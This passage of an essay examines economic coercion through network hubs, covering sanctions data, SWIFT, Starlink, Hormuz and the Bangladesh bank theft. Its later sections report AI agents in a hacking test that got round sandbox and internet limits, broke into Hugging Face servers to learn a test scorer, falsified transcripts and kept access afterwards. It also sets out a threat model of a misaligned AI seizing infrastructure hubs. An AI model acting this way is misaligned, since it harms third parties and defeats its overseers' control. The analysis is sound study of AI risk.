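A cut-off can ruin a country's economy without changing its government's policy. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations imposed a nearly total embargo, which cost Iraq roughly half its annual output. That December the economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, who ran the leading study of sanctions, told the US Congress that the embargo would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait within one or two years. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early in 1991. The embargo had not made Iraq give up any territory by then, but it had run for only a few months.

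A chokepoint can also lose its power when the people who depend on it find other routes. Cutting them off then does less damage, so they have less reason to give in to the next threat.

### How often sanctions change policy

Hufbauer reports in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* that sanctions succeeded in about a third of 224 episodes since 1914. He and his colleagues score each episode from 1 to 4 on both how far the sender got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, then multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success. An episode can therefore count as a success even if the sender got only part of what it wanted. The score leaves out economic damage and whether the sanctions satisfied voters who wanted their government to do something.

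The rate depends on what the sender wanted. Hufbauer's figures for 1970 to 2014 are:

| Sender's aim | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| Regime change or democratization | 22 | 51 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Weakening the target's military | 7 | 16 | 30% |
| Other major policy change | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 53 | 108 | 33% |

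When the United States imposed sanctions alone, it succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 but in 11 of 54 afterwards. Sanctions worked more often against countries that had been on good terms with the sender (46%) than against its adversaries (18%).

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the same record, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He argued that force had settled 18 of the 40, directly or indirectly. He found no evidence in eight others that the target had conceded what the sender demanded, and he judged that six were not cases of sanctions and three were unclear. That left five successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases. Pape thinks nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners. Governments can also find substitutes for lost goods or shift the losses onto groups with little power.

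Much of the gap between 34% and 4% arises because the two sides ask different questions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can achieve a political goal by themselves, so he gave no credit to sanctions that worked alongside force and left out trade disputes. The political scientist David Baldwin considered whether the two sides were "talking about different things". He had earlier argued that punishing a target for its refusal is a partial success. Pape objected that under this definition sanctions could never fail. Pape's strict test suits a government that wants to avoid a war. Hufbauer's is more useful to a government that will combine sanctions with other pressure, but it requires judging how much the sanctions contributed.

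A later, larger database, described by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) in *Economic Sanctions*, contains 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. About 600 sanctions programmes were in force in 2023, compared with about 200 a decade earlier. According to a New York Times account of the database (2022), senders at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and fully achieved about 35%.

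These rates may be too high because the coding relies on official statements and press reports (Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues, 2020, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). Governments have a reason to announce that their own sanctions worked. The success rate also depends on whether unfinished cases are counted. If 20 of 100 sanctions have succeeded, 30 have failed and 50 are still in force, the rate is 40% of finished cases but 20% of all cases. The recorded rate drops sharply after 1995, and many of the later sanctions have not ended.

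According to CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, the academic consensus is that conventional trade and financial sanctions produce some meaningful change in about 40% of cases, and most targeted sanctions in about 20%. Apart from Pape's, most estimates of the overall success rate fall between a third and a half because they count partial success.

### Threats that ended the dispute

Nearly all of these cases are sanctions that a government imposed, so they leave out threats that worked, such as the one against SWIFT in 2012.

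*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) examined 195 disputes in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American law requires officials to announce such threats, so researchers can find the disputes that ended before sanctions were imposed. In 135 disputes the United States never imposed sanctions, and it won significant concessions in 90 of them (67%). It imposed sanctions in the other 60 and won significant concessions in 25 (42%). Counting only imposed sanctions would miss 90 of the 115 successes.

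The lesson probably holds for larger disputes, but the percentages may differ, because a government can change a fishing rule more easily than it can abandon a war. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because a sender that expects a refusal may never make the threat.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) analysed threats and imposed sanctions together, using 842 cases from 1971 to 2000. Earlier studies had disagreed about what makes sanctions work, partly because each included different factors. The paper therefore ran a regression for every combination of 18 possible factors, 262,143 in all. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions were reliably linked to success for both threats and imposed sanctions.

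The first of these findings suggests that chokepoints can work, since they can impose severe costs. The second is less encouraging for a state that acts alone because its hub lets it do without partners. But institutions may tend to back demands that targets would have found easier to accept anyway, so the link does not prove that their support causes success.

### The argument that use destroys leverage

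In March 2016 Jack Lew, then the US Treasury secretary, warned that making access to the dollar conditional on following American foreign policy would encourage others to move to different currencies and financial systems. His warning outlines the erosion argument. Using a chokepoint shows everyone the danger of depending on it, so the target and bystanders who fear they will be next start building an alternative. As the alternative grows, the hub's share falls and later threats do less harm.

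Drezner adds that the first use of a hub as a weapon matters so much because it ends the reassurance that a government's long restraint had given everyone who joined the network. The states at the centre of these networks had been slow to see what they could do with them.

According to the share formula, a dominant hub can lose much of its leverage when its market share falls slightly, but lock-in slows users from leaving. We can therefore use the erosion argument to predict that the hub's share will fall, but not whether that will take five years or fifty.

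### Russia's preparations after 2014

Russia had eight years to prepare for the financial sanctions of 2022. In March 2014, after it annexed Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks under American sanctions, and later that year British officials proposed disconnecting Russia from SWIFT. Russia created a state-run company that took over processing domestic card payments in 2015, including those on Visa and Mastercard cards, and launched its own card, Mir. The central bank built a messaging system, SPFS, which carried about a fifth of domestic financial messages by 2021.

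These systems worked at home. When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, their Russian-issued cards stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops.

Abroad, Russia's payment systems needed foreign banks to take part, and those banks had more to lose from US sanctions. Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir cards in September 2022, after the US Treasury warned that helping Mir expand could expose them to sanctions. In early 2024 the Russian central bank said SPFS, its alternative to SWIFT, had 159 foreign participants in 20 countries, equal to less than 2% of SWIFT's membership. That November the Treasury warned that it might penalize foreign banks for joining SPFS.

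Russia's reserves had a similar weakness. The central bank cut the dollar's share of them from more than 40% in early 2018 to about 11% by January 2022, but by then it held about a third of them in euros. The European Union joined the freeze, so moving from dollars to euros had protected little of the money.

The yuan helped more, growing from less than 1% of Russia's export payments at the start of 2022 to about a third by the end of 2023. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry, and in 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. A country under sanctions can change how it is paid within two years, but its new partners may still be vulnerable to the old hub.

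### China's system, Europe's attempt and the dollar's share

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, opened in October 2015. It settles payments in yuan, as the American system CHIPS does in dollars, and many CIPS users still send their instructions over SWIFT.

CIPS handled about 97 trillion yuan in 2022 and about 175 trillion (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, growing about 35% a year. At its 2025 pace, CHIPS settles $24 trillion in 12 business days. If CIPS kept growing at the same rate and CHIPS stopped growing, CIPS would take about ten years to catch up. Even then, a yuan payment would not fully replace a dollar payment, because companies can spend yuan easily in China but less easily elsewhere.

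In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain made their own attempt, founding INSTEX to let companies trade with Iran without sending money across its border. A European importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a European company that had sold medicine to Iran, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. Its shareholders decided to close it in 2023, blaming Iran for blocking further deals. But INSTEX also solved only the payment problem, so a European company with American customers could still face penalties for the trade itself.

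The dollar's share of the world's disclosed currency reserves fell from about 72% in 2001 to about 57% in 2025, according to International Monetary Fund figures. The decline averaged a little over half a percentage point a year and did not clearly speed up after the West froze Russia's reserves in 2022. The yuan's share is only about 2%. However, these figures leave out gold. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of it in each of the three years from 2022 to 2024, and some of those purchases were probably a reaction to the freeze.

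Sanctions on banks depend more on how people pay than on reserves, which are savings. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of 89% of foreign exchange trades, according to the Bank for International Settlements, compared with 90% in 2001. The yuan was on one side of 8.5%, up from 7% in 2022. (The shares add up to 200% because every trade involves two currencies.) So far, bystanders have built alternatives but haven't moved much of their business to them.

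### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

About a fifth of the world's oil supply passed through the Strait of Hormuz before 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. Iran responded by forbidding passage, then boarded and attacked merchant ships and laid mines, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026).

By late April, hardly any ships were crossing the Strait of Hormuz and oil cost more than $100 a barrel (Prem and Lee, 2026, *Dual Hormuz Blockade Cuts Ship Transits to Near Zero*). Petrol prices rose in the United States too. The United States now aimed to reopen a strait that had been open before the war, and the pressure on prices led it to lift some sanctions on Iranian oil.

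In June the two governments signed a memorandum that was supposed to reopen the strait and end the war. Iran took it to mean that Iran alone would supervise the traffic. In early July Iran fired on ships, and the United States resumed its attacks. Both sides paused later that month. Iran had won negotiations and some temporary relief on oil, but no lasting settlement.

The closure also became more expensive for Iran. Its own tankers could leave at first, but then the US Navy blockaded its ports. Most of the Iranian-linked ships that left the Gulf in late April got no further than the Gulf of Oman. By October American forces had turned back or redirected 138 commercial vessels, according to Shafaq News' *UKMTO* (2026).

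Saudi Arabia could send some oil around the Strait of Hormuz through a pipeline to the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates could use one to the Gulf of Oman. One report puts the share of crude that bypasses the strait at about 40%, up from 17% before the war. That increase exaggerates the rerouting, because the share also rises when less oil passes through the strait. If pipelines carried 17 of every 100 barrels before the war and still carried 17 after the strait's traffic fell from 83 barrels to about 25, their share would reach 40% even though they carried no more oil.

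A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint says the existing pipelines cannot replace the strait and are also open to attack. New pipelines would take years to build, and governments may lose interest once the crisis passes. In the same article, Newman warns that countries that stop relying on one chokepoint may create another. Europe, for example, replaced much of its Russian gas with American gas.

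At the end of November 2026 some ships were still crossing the Strait of Hormuz, but it was not safe. US naval data recorded about 32 American-assisted crossings a day between 22 and 25 November, compared with an average of 138 vessels a day in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). A tracker that counts only ships with their transponders on showed 5.4 a day, about 6% of its pre-war figure.

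Attackers hit 17 tankers between 1 and 26 November. If about 35 ships a day crossed in that period, that is roughly one hit for every 54 crossings. Iran said on 10 November that it would not reopen the Strait of Hormuz until the United States met its conditions. Washington says its escorted lanes are open, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*.

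### A chokepoint held by force

Hormuz only partly fits Farrell and Newman's 2019 theory. Most of the Gulf's oil exports pass through the strait, and whoever controls it can interfere with trade between other countries, such as Kuwait's sales to Japan. But Iran has no legal authority to stop that trade. The shipping lanes through the narrows lie in Omani waters, and the international traffic scheme set up in 1968 rules out tolls and discriminatory measures, as the head of the International Maritime Organization pointed out in April (The Maritime Executive, *Traffic Confusion in the Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

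Iran has tried to make its control of the Strait of Hormuz look like jurisdiction. It created a Persian Gulf Strait Authority that issues transit permits, and it wants to charge fees. The Atlantic Council's *The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is a heavy blow* (2026) cites a precedent in Denmark, which charged ships to pass through its straits from 1429 to 1857. The Atlantic Council fears other coastal states will now try the same thing.

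If force can replace legal authority, more states can use chokepoints than the theory implies, including states with small economies and few allies. But force is harder to sustain. An order to SWIFT stays in effect until the government withdraws it, and naval escorts cannot get payments past it. Iran has to keep attacking ships to keep its threat believable, and the United States can respond with escorts and a blockade. Even so, many shipowners stay away although most crossings succeed, much as banks behave under sanctions.

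### The academic critics and the reply

Drezner's 2021 volume gathers much of the scholarly criticism. Drezner accepts that hub power is real but thinks it mainly makes coercion more common, while targets' reasons for giving in or refusing stay mostly the same. A state with a hub needs fewer allies and can impose sanctions more easily, so it tries them more often, including against friendly states. Drezner also reports that many attempts failed because targets had anticipated the threat. The sanctions record supports his claim that hub power makes coercion more common, and Russia's domestic payment systems partly support his claim about anticipation.

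His judgement that China weakened its own leverage with its 2010 rare-earth embargo has held up less well. After more than a decade of looking for other suppliers, Japan still buys about 60% of its rare earths from China, and in 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, with greater effect.

Energy is a better case for the critics. Mikhail Krutikhin's chapter describes Russia's use of its gas company, Gazprom, against Europe as ineffective. After the 2022 invasion, Russian pipelines' share of the European Union's gas imports fell from more than 40% to about 11% in three years, at great expense to Europe. Unlike users of a payment network, European buyers could each switch to gas shipped from elsewhere.

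Thomas Oatley, who wrote one of the volume's two chapters on finance, had already studied the shape of the financial network with colleagues in 2013. They found that the United States became even more central after the 2008 crisis, although the crisis began there. This is evidence against the quick erosion of a hub's position. Trouble at the edge of such a network tends to stay local, while trouble at the centre spreads everywhere, so a government that damages its own hub puts the whole network at risk.

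In the closing chapter, where they answer the other contributors, Farrell and Newman argue that weaponization is not a stable equilibrium, because each use gives other states a reason to protect themselves, retaliate or leave. They expect leaving to take longer than the more optimistic critics do, and the payment figures support this. So far, other states have copied the technique faster than they have abandoned the American hubs. China wrote export rules modelled on Washington's, and Iran began issuing permits for a strait it does not own.

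## Four ways to control a hub

Iran holds up ships in the Strait of Hormuz without legal authority. The United States has the authority to make a bank freeze a payment but relies on the bank's staff to do it. People say both governments control a chokepoint, but they have different powers and could lose them in different ways. Farrell and Newman mostly discuss states with authority over a hub, and in their account the businesses that run the hubs have few choices to make.

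"Control" of a hub can mean any of four things:

- Legal control is authority over the body that runs the hub, such as the EU's authority over SWIFT.
- Operational control is running the hub, as SWIFT's own staff do.
- Covert access is entry by intrusion, without the operator's knowledge.
- Influence is the ability to shape the decisions of those who run the hub.

| | What the holder can see | Whom the holder can exclude | How long it lasts | Who can end it |
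|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal control | Records the law lets it demand | Anyone the law lets it name, if the operator obeys | Until the law changes or the hub moves | Courts, lawmakers, or an operator that moves its records abroad |
| Operational control | Everything the system records, except what users encrypt | Any user, often within minutes | As long as the holder keeps the equipment, staff and passwords | The owners, or a state with authority over them |
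| Covert access | Whatever the compromised account or machine can open | Usually a few users, briefly | Until the operator notices | The operator |
| Influence | What the decision-makers share | Those the decision-makers agree to exclude | As long as they keep listening | The decision-makers |

One body can hold more than one kind of control. The Federal Reserve, for example, both runs Fedwire and writes many of its rules. At most hubs, though, control is split among parties that sometimes want different things.

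### SWIFT's choice in 2018

In the autumn of 2018, the United States wanted SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks again, but the EU's updated blocking statute forbade it to comply. SWIFT is a Belgian company, so the EU had the clearer legal authority over it.

The American threat was more serious. According to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Disconnects From Iran's Banks*, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said SWIFT might face sanctions if it worked with the roughly 50 banks on the American list. Because sanctions on SWIFT would also have hurt American banks, which depend on it, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Not very SWIFT* (2018) discussed sanctioning individual SWIFT board members instead, most of them EU citizens. The board members could have sued for their losses under the blocking statute, but the article predicted a long legal battle in European and American courts. It also said SWIFT was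 unlikely to retaliate, because so much of its revenue came from dollar payments and American banks.

On 5 November SWIFT suspended some of the Iranian banks, as Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reported. SWIFT still called itself a "global and neutral service provider" in a statement quoted in an AFP story that Inquirer ran as *US sanctions* (2018). SWIFT described the step as "regrettable", and so did the European Commission, according to *Sanctions*, a report on Iranian.com. The same report said that SWIFT now risked punishment from Brussels instead, but no penalty is publicly known to have followed.

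The small number of sanctioned banks helps to explain SWIFT's choice. DW's *SWIFT slows Trump's Iran sanctions* (2018) counted more than 10,000 banks on the network, so the 50 sanctioned banks would have made up less than 0.5% of them even if all 50 had been connected. SWIFT's member banks also own it, and many had American business to protect, so they might have preferred to comply even without a threat to SWIFT itself.

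Washington and Brussels both depended on SWIFT's staff, who alone could disconnect the banks or keep them connected. The EU's legal control failed because SWIFT had less to lose by breaking EU law than by defying the United States. When two states claim authority over a hub, its operator can choose which to obey, though the penalties may leave it little real choice.

### Who decides where Starlink works

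Since the first weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine has legal authority over the terminals on its territory, but SpaceX can disable them from California.

In September 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture, according to three people familiar with the order. Reuters cited them in an investigation that Deccan Herald carried as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Brovko writes in her *Reuters* summary of the investigation that SpaceX deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian units lost contact with drones and artillery, and a plan to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav ran into trouble. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to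 Particle News' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations. Daily Asian Age (2025), which carried the same investigation, reports that Reuters could not establish whether American officials discussed the outage with Musk afterwards. If the account is right, a private owner changed the course of a battle, and the American government, which has authority over his company, may have learned of it from the Ukrainians.

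In a better-known episode from the same month, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said he had ordered coverage there to be disabled during the attack, but Isaacson later corrected this, because coverage had never been on. Refusing a new service is a smaller step than withdrawing an existing one, but it had much the same effect on the attack.

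American senators objected that no official had made the decision. Senator Jack Reed told Fortune (2023) that "neither Elon Musk, nor any private citizen, can have the last word" on national security. By then the Pentagon had begun to buy Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract that gave it a say in the terms.

Ukraine had influence of its own. In January 2026 a Russian drone flew towards the president's office in Kyiv. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, showed Musk evidence that Russia was guiding long-range drones with Starlink terminals. UNN's *Musk blocked Starlink terminals for Russian troops*, citing *The Atlantic*, reports that SpaceX then wrote software in about a day that connects only terminals on an approved list. Ukraine's government registers approved terminals and SpaceX blocks all others, so the two now share the decision about who may connect.

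The list took effect early on 5 February, and Russian terminals along the front stopped working. Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* reported that Ukrainian commanders disagreed about how much this helped. One said Russian assaults had slowed, while another had noticed no difference. A drone operator expected the advantage to last only a few weeks. Some Ukrainian soldiers who had not registered their private terminals also lost service.

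That influence did not protect Ukraine for long. On 14 October 2026 its forces reported a new speed limit on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The limit disconnected equipment on fast-moving drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser quoted in Xinhua's *Ukraine says SpaceX restricts military Starlink services, disrupting drone missions* (2026), said that the army had received no warning and that the limit had disrupted several missions.

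Nobody accepted responsibility. Musk said the US military, and ultimately the president, decided on any limits. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rejected this, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who said the order came from within the White House. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) reports that one senior official said it had not come from Trump, and that other officials told Axios the administration was not involved. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk gave the order himself and that Trump had it reversed.

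It is also unclear whether the restriction has fully ended. Ukrainian media reported on 15 October that service had fully resumed, and Trump announced that it was back. But *Ukraine still reports issues with Starshield, despite Trump announcing restoration of access*, in The Brussels Times, quoted a defence ministry source who said terminals were still losing the signal at 161 km/h (100 mph).

Operational control can have visible effects while the person who gave the order stays hidden. Ukraine could measure the speed at which its drones lost their connection, but it could not tell from that whether to appeal to SpaceX, the Pentagon or the White House. By contrast, when the EU cut off Iran's banks in 2012, it published the decision, so anyone could see who made it and which banks it covered.

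### The theft from Bangladesh's central bank

On 4 February 2016, thieves who had hacked into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank began sending payment orders over SWIFT in the bank's name. They sent 35 orders, worth $951 million in total, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept dollars. In 2018, American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft.

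The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. One, for $20 million, was meant for a foundation in Sri Lanka whose name the thieves had misspelt. A bank along the route queried the spelling, and the money went back. The other four orders put $81 million into accounts at a bank in Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos. Bangladesh later recovered about $15 million of the $81 million.

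The Fed stopped much of the remaining $850 million by luck. The thieves had addressed payments to a branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a ship and a shipping company under American sanctions on Iran. The match in sanctions screening drew attention to the orders, and the Fed's staff held them and asked Bangladesh for an explanation.

The thieves had planned around the calendar. Friday was a day off in Dhaka, the New York Fed closed for the weekend just as Dhaka returned to work, and Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. They also disabled the printer that normally produced a paper record of the bank's messages. This gained them about four days.

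The thieves took about 8.5% of what they had tried to steal, still a large sum, but they gained no control over SWIFT. Their access came through a single member, so they could do only what that member could do. They could spend Bangladesh's money but could not read other banks' messages, disconnect anyone or change the rules. SWIFT said its central network had not been compromised, and it later required its members to meet minimum security standards.

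Covert access is also hard to turn into leverage. Unlike a thief, a state using covert access to coerce a target has to make a demand, and the warned target will look for the intruder. If the thieves had threatened to empty the account unless Bangladesh changed some policy, the bank could have called the New York Fed and stopped all payments.

Ransomware gangs get around this difficulty by locking a victim's files before making their demand. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast, shut its pipeline for several days after such an attack and paid about $4.4 million. The attackers would have had less leverage if the company had been able to restore its systems quickly from backups.

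Intruders who only read data can stay longer. In the SolarWinds operation, which the United States attributed to Russian intelligence, spies hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network software from about March 2020. A security company discovered the operation that December, after the spies had got into several US government departments. Covert access therefore suits the panopticon effect better than the chokepoint effect.

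### AI agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a hub, the AI model library Hugging Face, which Nvidia has since arranged to buy. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions and carried out the break-in.

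Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined in quickly.

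The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. In each task, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents had already obtained the code by cheating but, according to their recorded reasoning, believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got it. They expected to find clues at Hugging Face.

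The two reports differ slightly on what the agents wanted. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions. Neither report found that the agents set out to control Hugging Face. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat.

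These conclusions rest mostly on the agents' own records. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any important removals. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. An agent's written reasoning also may not fully explain its behaviour. Still, the messages of hundreds of agents point to the same motive, which makes a hidden common purpose unlikely.

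According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys, some internal data and four private collections of code, and had administrator-level powers over one group of connected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets, and found that the software the company distributes was clean.

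In the table's terms, the agents saw a little and excluded nobody. Their access might have let them disrupt part of the service or read much more, but they were looking for something else. The incident is evidence that current AI agents can enter a hub, but much weaker evidence about what they could do with one if they kept it.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI began a separate investigation after an alert about unusual activity on its systems. On 20 July it found that credentials its agents had collected were the ones Hugging Face had reported stolen. It disclosed its role on 21 July in a notice it has since updated (OpenAI, 2026).

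OpenAI missed several signs that could have alerted it sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert about the same hacking test and decided it could continue. The people who handled another incident on 5 July did not know the message board was significant, and the tests resumed two days later.

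The attack had begun to fade before anyone stopped it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents, including those that had coordinated the attack, had reached the end of their runs, and the rest had found little of use. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the main one. Unlike the Bangladesh thieves, who could return home with the money, an AI agent that runs on its developer's computers depends on the developer to keep it running.

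Access can still outlast the agents that gained it. On 19 July, agents from a different research model regained administrator powers over one of OpenAI's internal servers, using material that earlier agents had left behind. Ending one intruder's run is therefore not enough unless the operator also finds and replaces everything the intruder copied.

The agents also used one customer's account at a storage service, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. Neither gave them control of the storage service or Modal itself. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident.

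### Where AI already informs decisions at hubs

Hub operators also let AI work inside their hubs. Hugging Face uses language models to sort security alerts, which helped expose the July intrusion. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one, and Hugging Face had no quick way to overrule them. It turned to GLM-5.2, an openly published Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Its staff could overrule that model's analysis when they disagreed with it.

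In payments, AI mostly advises. Since 2025 SWIFT has offered members a fraud service that uses AI to compare new payments with patterns in past ones. A suspicious payment raises an alert, and the member bank decides whether to let it through. Visa, however, can approve or decline card payments for a bank whose systems fail, and since 2020 it has offered a neural network that imitates the bank's usual decisions. The bank can withdraw from the service, but it cannot review each payment while its own systems are down.

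Sanctions screening produces enormous numbers of false alerts, as the Jupiter Street match would have been on an ordinary day. In a 2025 experiment on test data by Federal Reserve economists, language models cut false alerts by 92% compared with the best conventional name-matching method and found more of the true matches. Banks already use machine learning to spot suspicious transactions, and HSBC has said that its system finds more financial crime with 60% fewer alerts. Bank employees can overrule the software, as can the regulators above them.

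The value of that power depends on what people see. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 alerts a day and a model ranks them. Staff check the top 100 and can overrule the model on any of those. If three real matches lie among the other 900, and a supervisor checks 20 of these at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 6.5%. The model has in effect decided the unchecked cases, although nobody gave it that authority.

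The public evidence is thinnest for export licensing. In the United States the Commerce Department reviews applications with the departments of Defense, State and Energy, and officials can take disagreements to higher committees and finally to the president. Little in the public record suggests that AI makes these decisions. But exporters use software to check customers against government lists. If the software flags a buyer, the company may turn the buyer away without ever applying for a licence, which leaves officials no decision to review.

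AI has the most direct operational role in the cloud. Since 2018 an AI system has adjusted the cooling in some of Google's data centres by itself. Separate software rejects instructions outside safe limits, and staff can take back control at any time. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let an AI coding tool, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. The tool deleted and rebuilt part of the system, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the permissions an employee had set and said the failure affected only a cost-tracking service in one region.

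## What hub control would offer an AI system

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If such a system gained control of a payment network or a cloud platform, it might be able to spy on users or cut them off, as governments have done. No AI system is known to have used a hub this way, so whether doing so would give it lasting power is mostly a matter of inference.

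Little published writing connects AI risk with chokepoints, and most of it is about people using them. Just Security defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation, so the one applying pressure is a government or a company. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use "chokepoint" to mean limits on who can obtain powerful AI. Writers on misaligned systems tend to mention hubs only in passing. For example, an Effective Altruism Forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists taking control of critical infrastructure among the ways such a system might seek power.

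The argument that a hub would give an AI system lasting power needs five premises:

1. Whoever directs a hub can watch its users and exclude them.
2. An AI system could come to direct a hub through legal control, operational control, covert access or influence.
3. It would keep that position long enough to use it.
4. The people it threatened would comply instead of switching to another service, disconnecting the system or retaking the hub.
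5. It could make its gains last.

The argument combines Farrell and Newman's theory about states with claims about how AI systems might behave. None of the main writers on AI risk sets it out in this form.

### Watching and excluding

Governments have shown that whoever directs a hub can monitor its users and cut them off. The US Treasury read SWIFT's records for years, and SWIFT has twice disconnected Iranian banks under political pressure. An AI system's share of this power would depend on its job. A system that can put payments on hold can exclude people by itself, while one that only recommends holds needs a person to approve them.

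In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend applying the cybersecurity principle of "least privilege" to AI systems. Under this principle, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. A payment hub could apply it by letting an AI system raise alerts but not hold payments.

If the operator kept the power to block payments and checked the system's recommendations, this would limit the system's ability to exclude much more than its ability to observe, because the system has to read payments to screen them. The hub could show it only a random tenth of payments, but the system would then see both halves of a two-payment route from Madrid to Beirut only 1% of the time. That would make it safer but nearly useless for tracing money. The premise that a system working at a hub gains the hub's powers therefore holds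 fairly well for observation, but it holds for exclusion only where the operator has given the system the power to block or has stopped checking its recommendations.

### How an AI system could come to direct a hub

Legal control is the least likely route, since governments and courts do not generally recognize AI systems as having authority. A system would have to work through officials who have it. Covert access is easier to imagine after the break-in at Hugging Face, although the agents there made little use of what they reached. An AI system could gain operational control and influence through an ordinary job.

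Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will push companies to give AI systems such jobs. They expect AI to eventually make faster and better decisions than people, so a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that does not. Suppose a payment hub raises 10,000 alerts a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one. The reviews would take about 833 hours a day, or 104 people working eight-hour shifts. A rival that lets an AI system settle most alerts without human review avoids most of this cost and releases legitimate payments sooner.

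In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith explains why people might deploy a misaligned AI system. He accepts that companies will not knowingly use a system that obviously misbehaves, but he worries about systems that are very useful and behave well in tests. He compares them to a new species of chimpanzee, cleverer than people, that will design vaccines and win elections for its keepers in exchange for food and entertainment. Even if the keepers know that the chimpanzees would seize power in some circumstances, the benefits are hard to refuse, and anyone who refuses falls behind rivals who accept.

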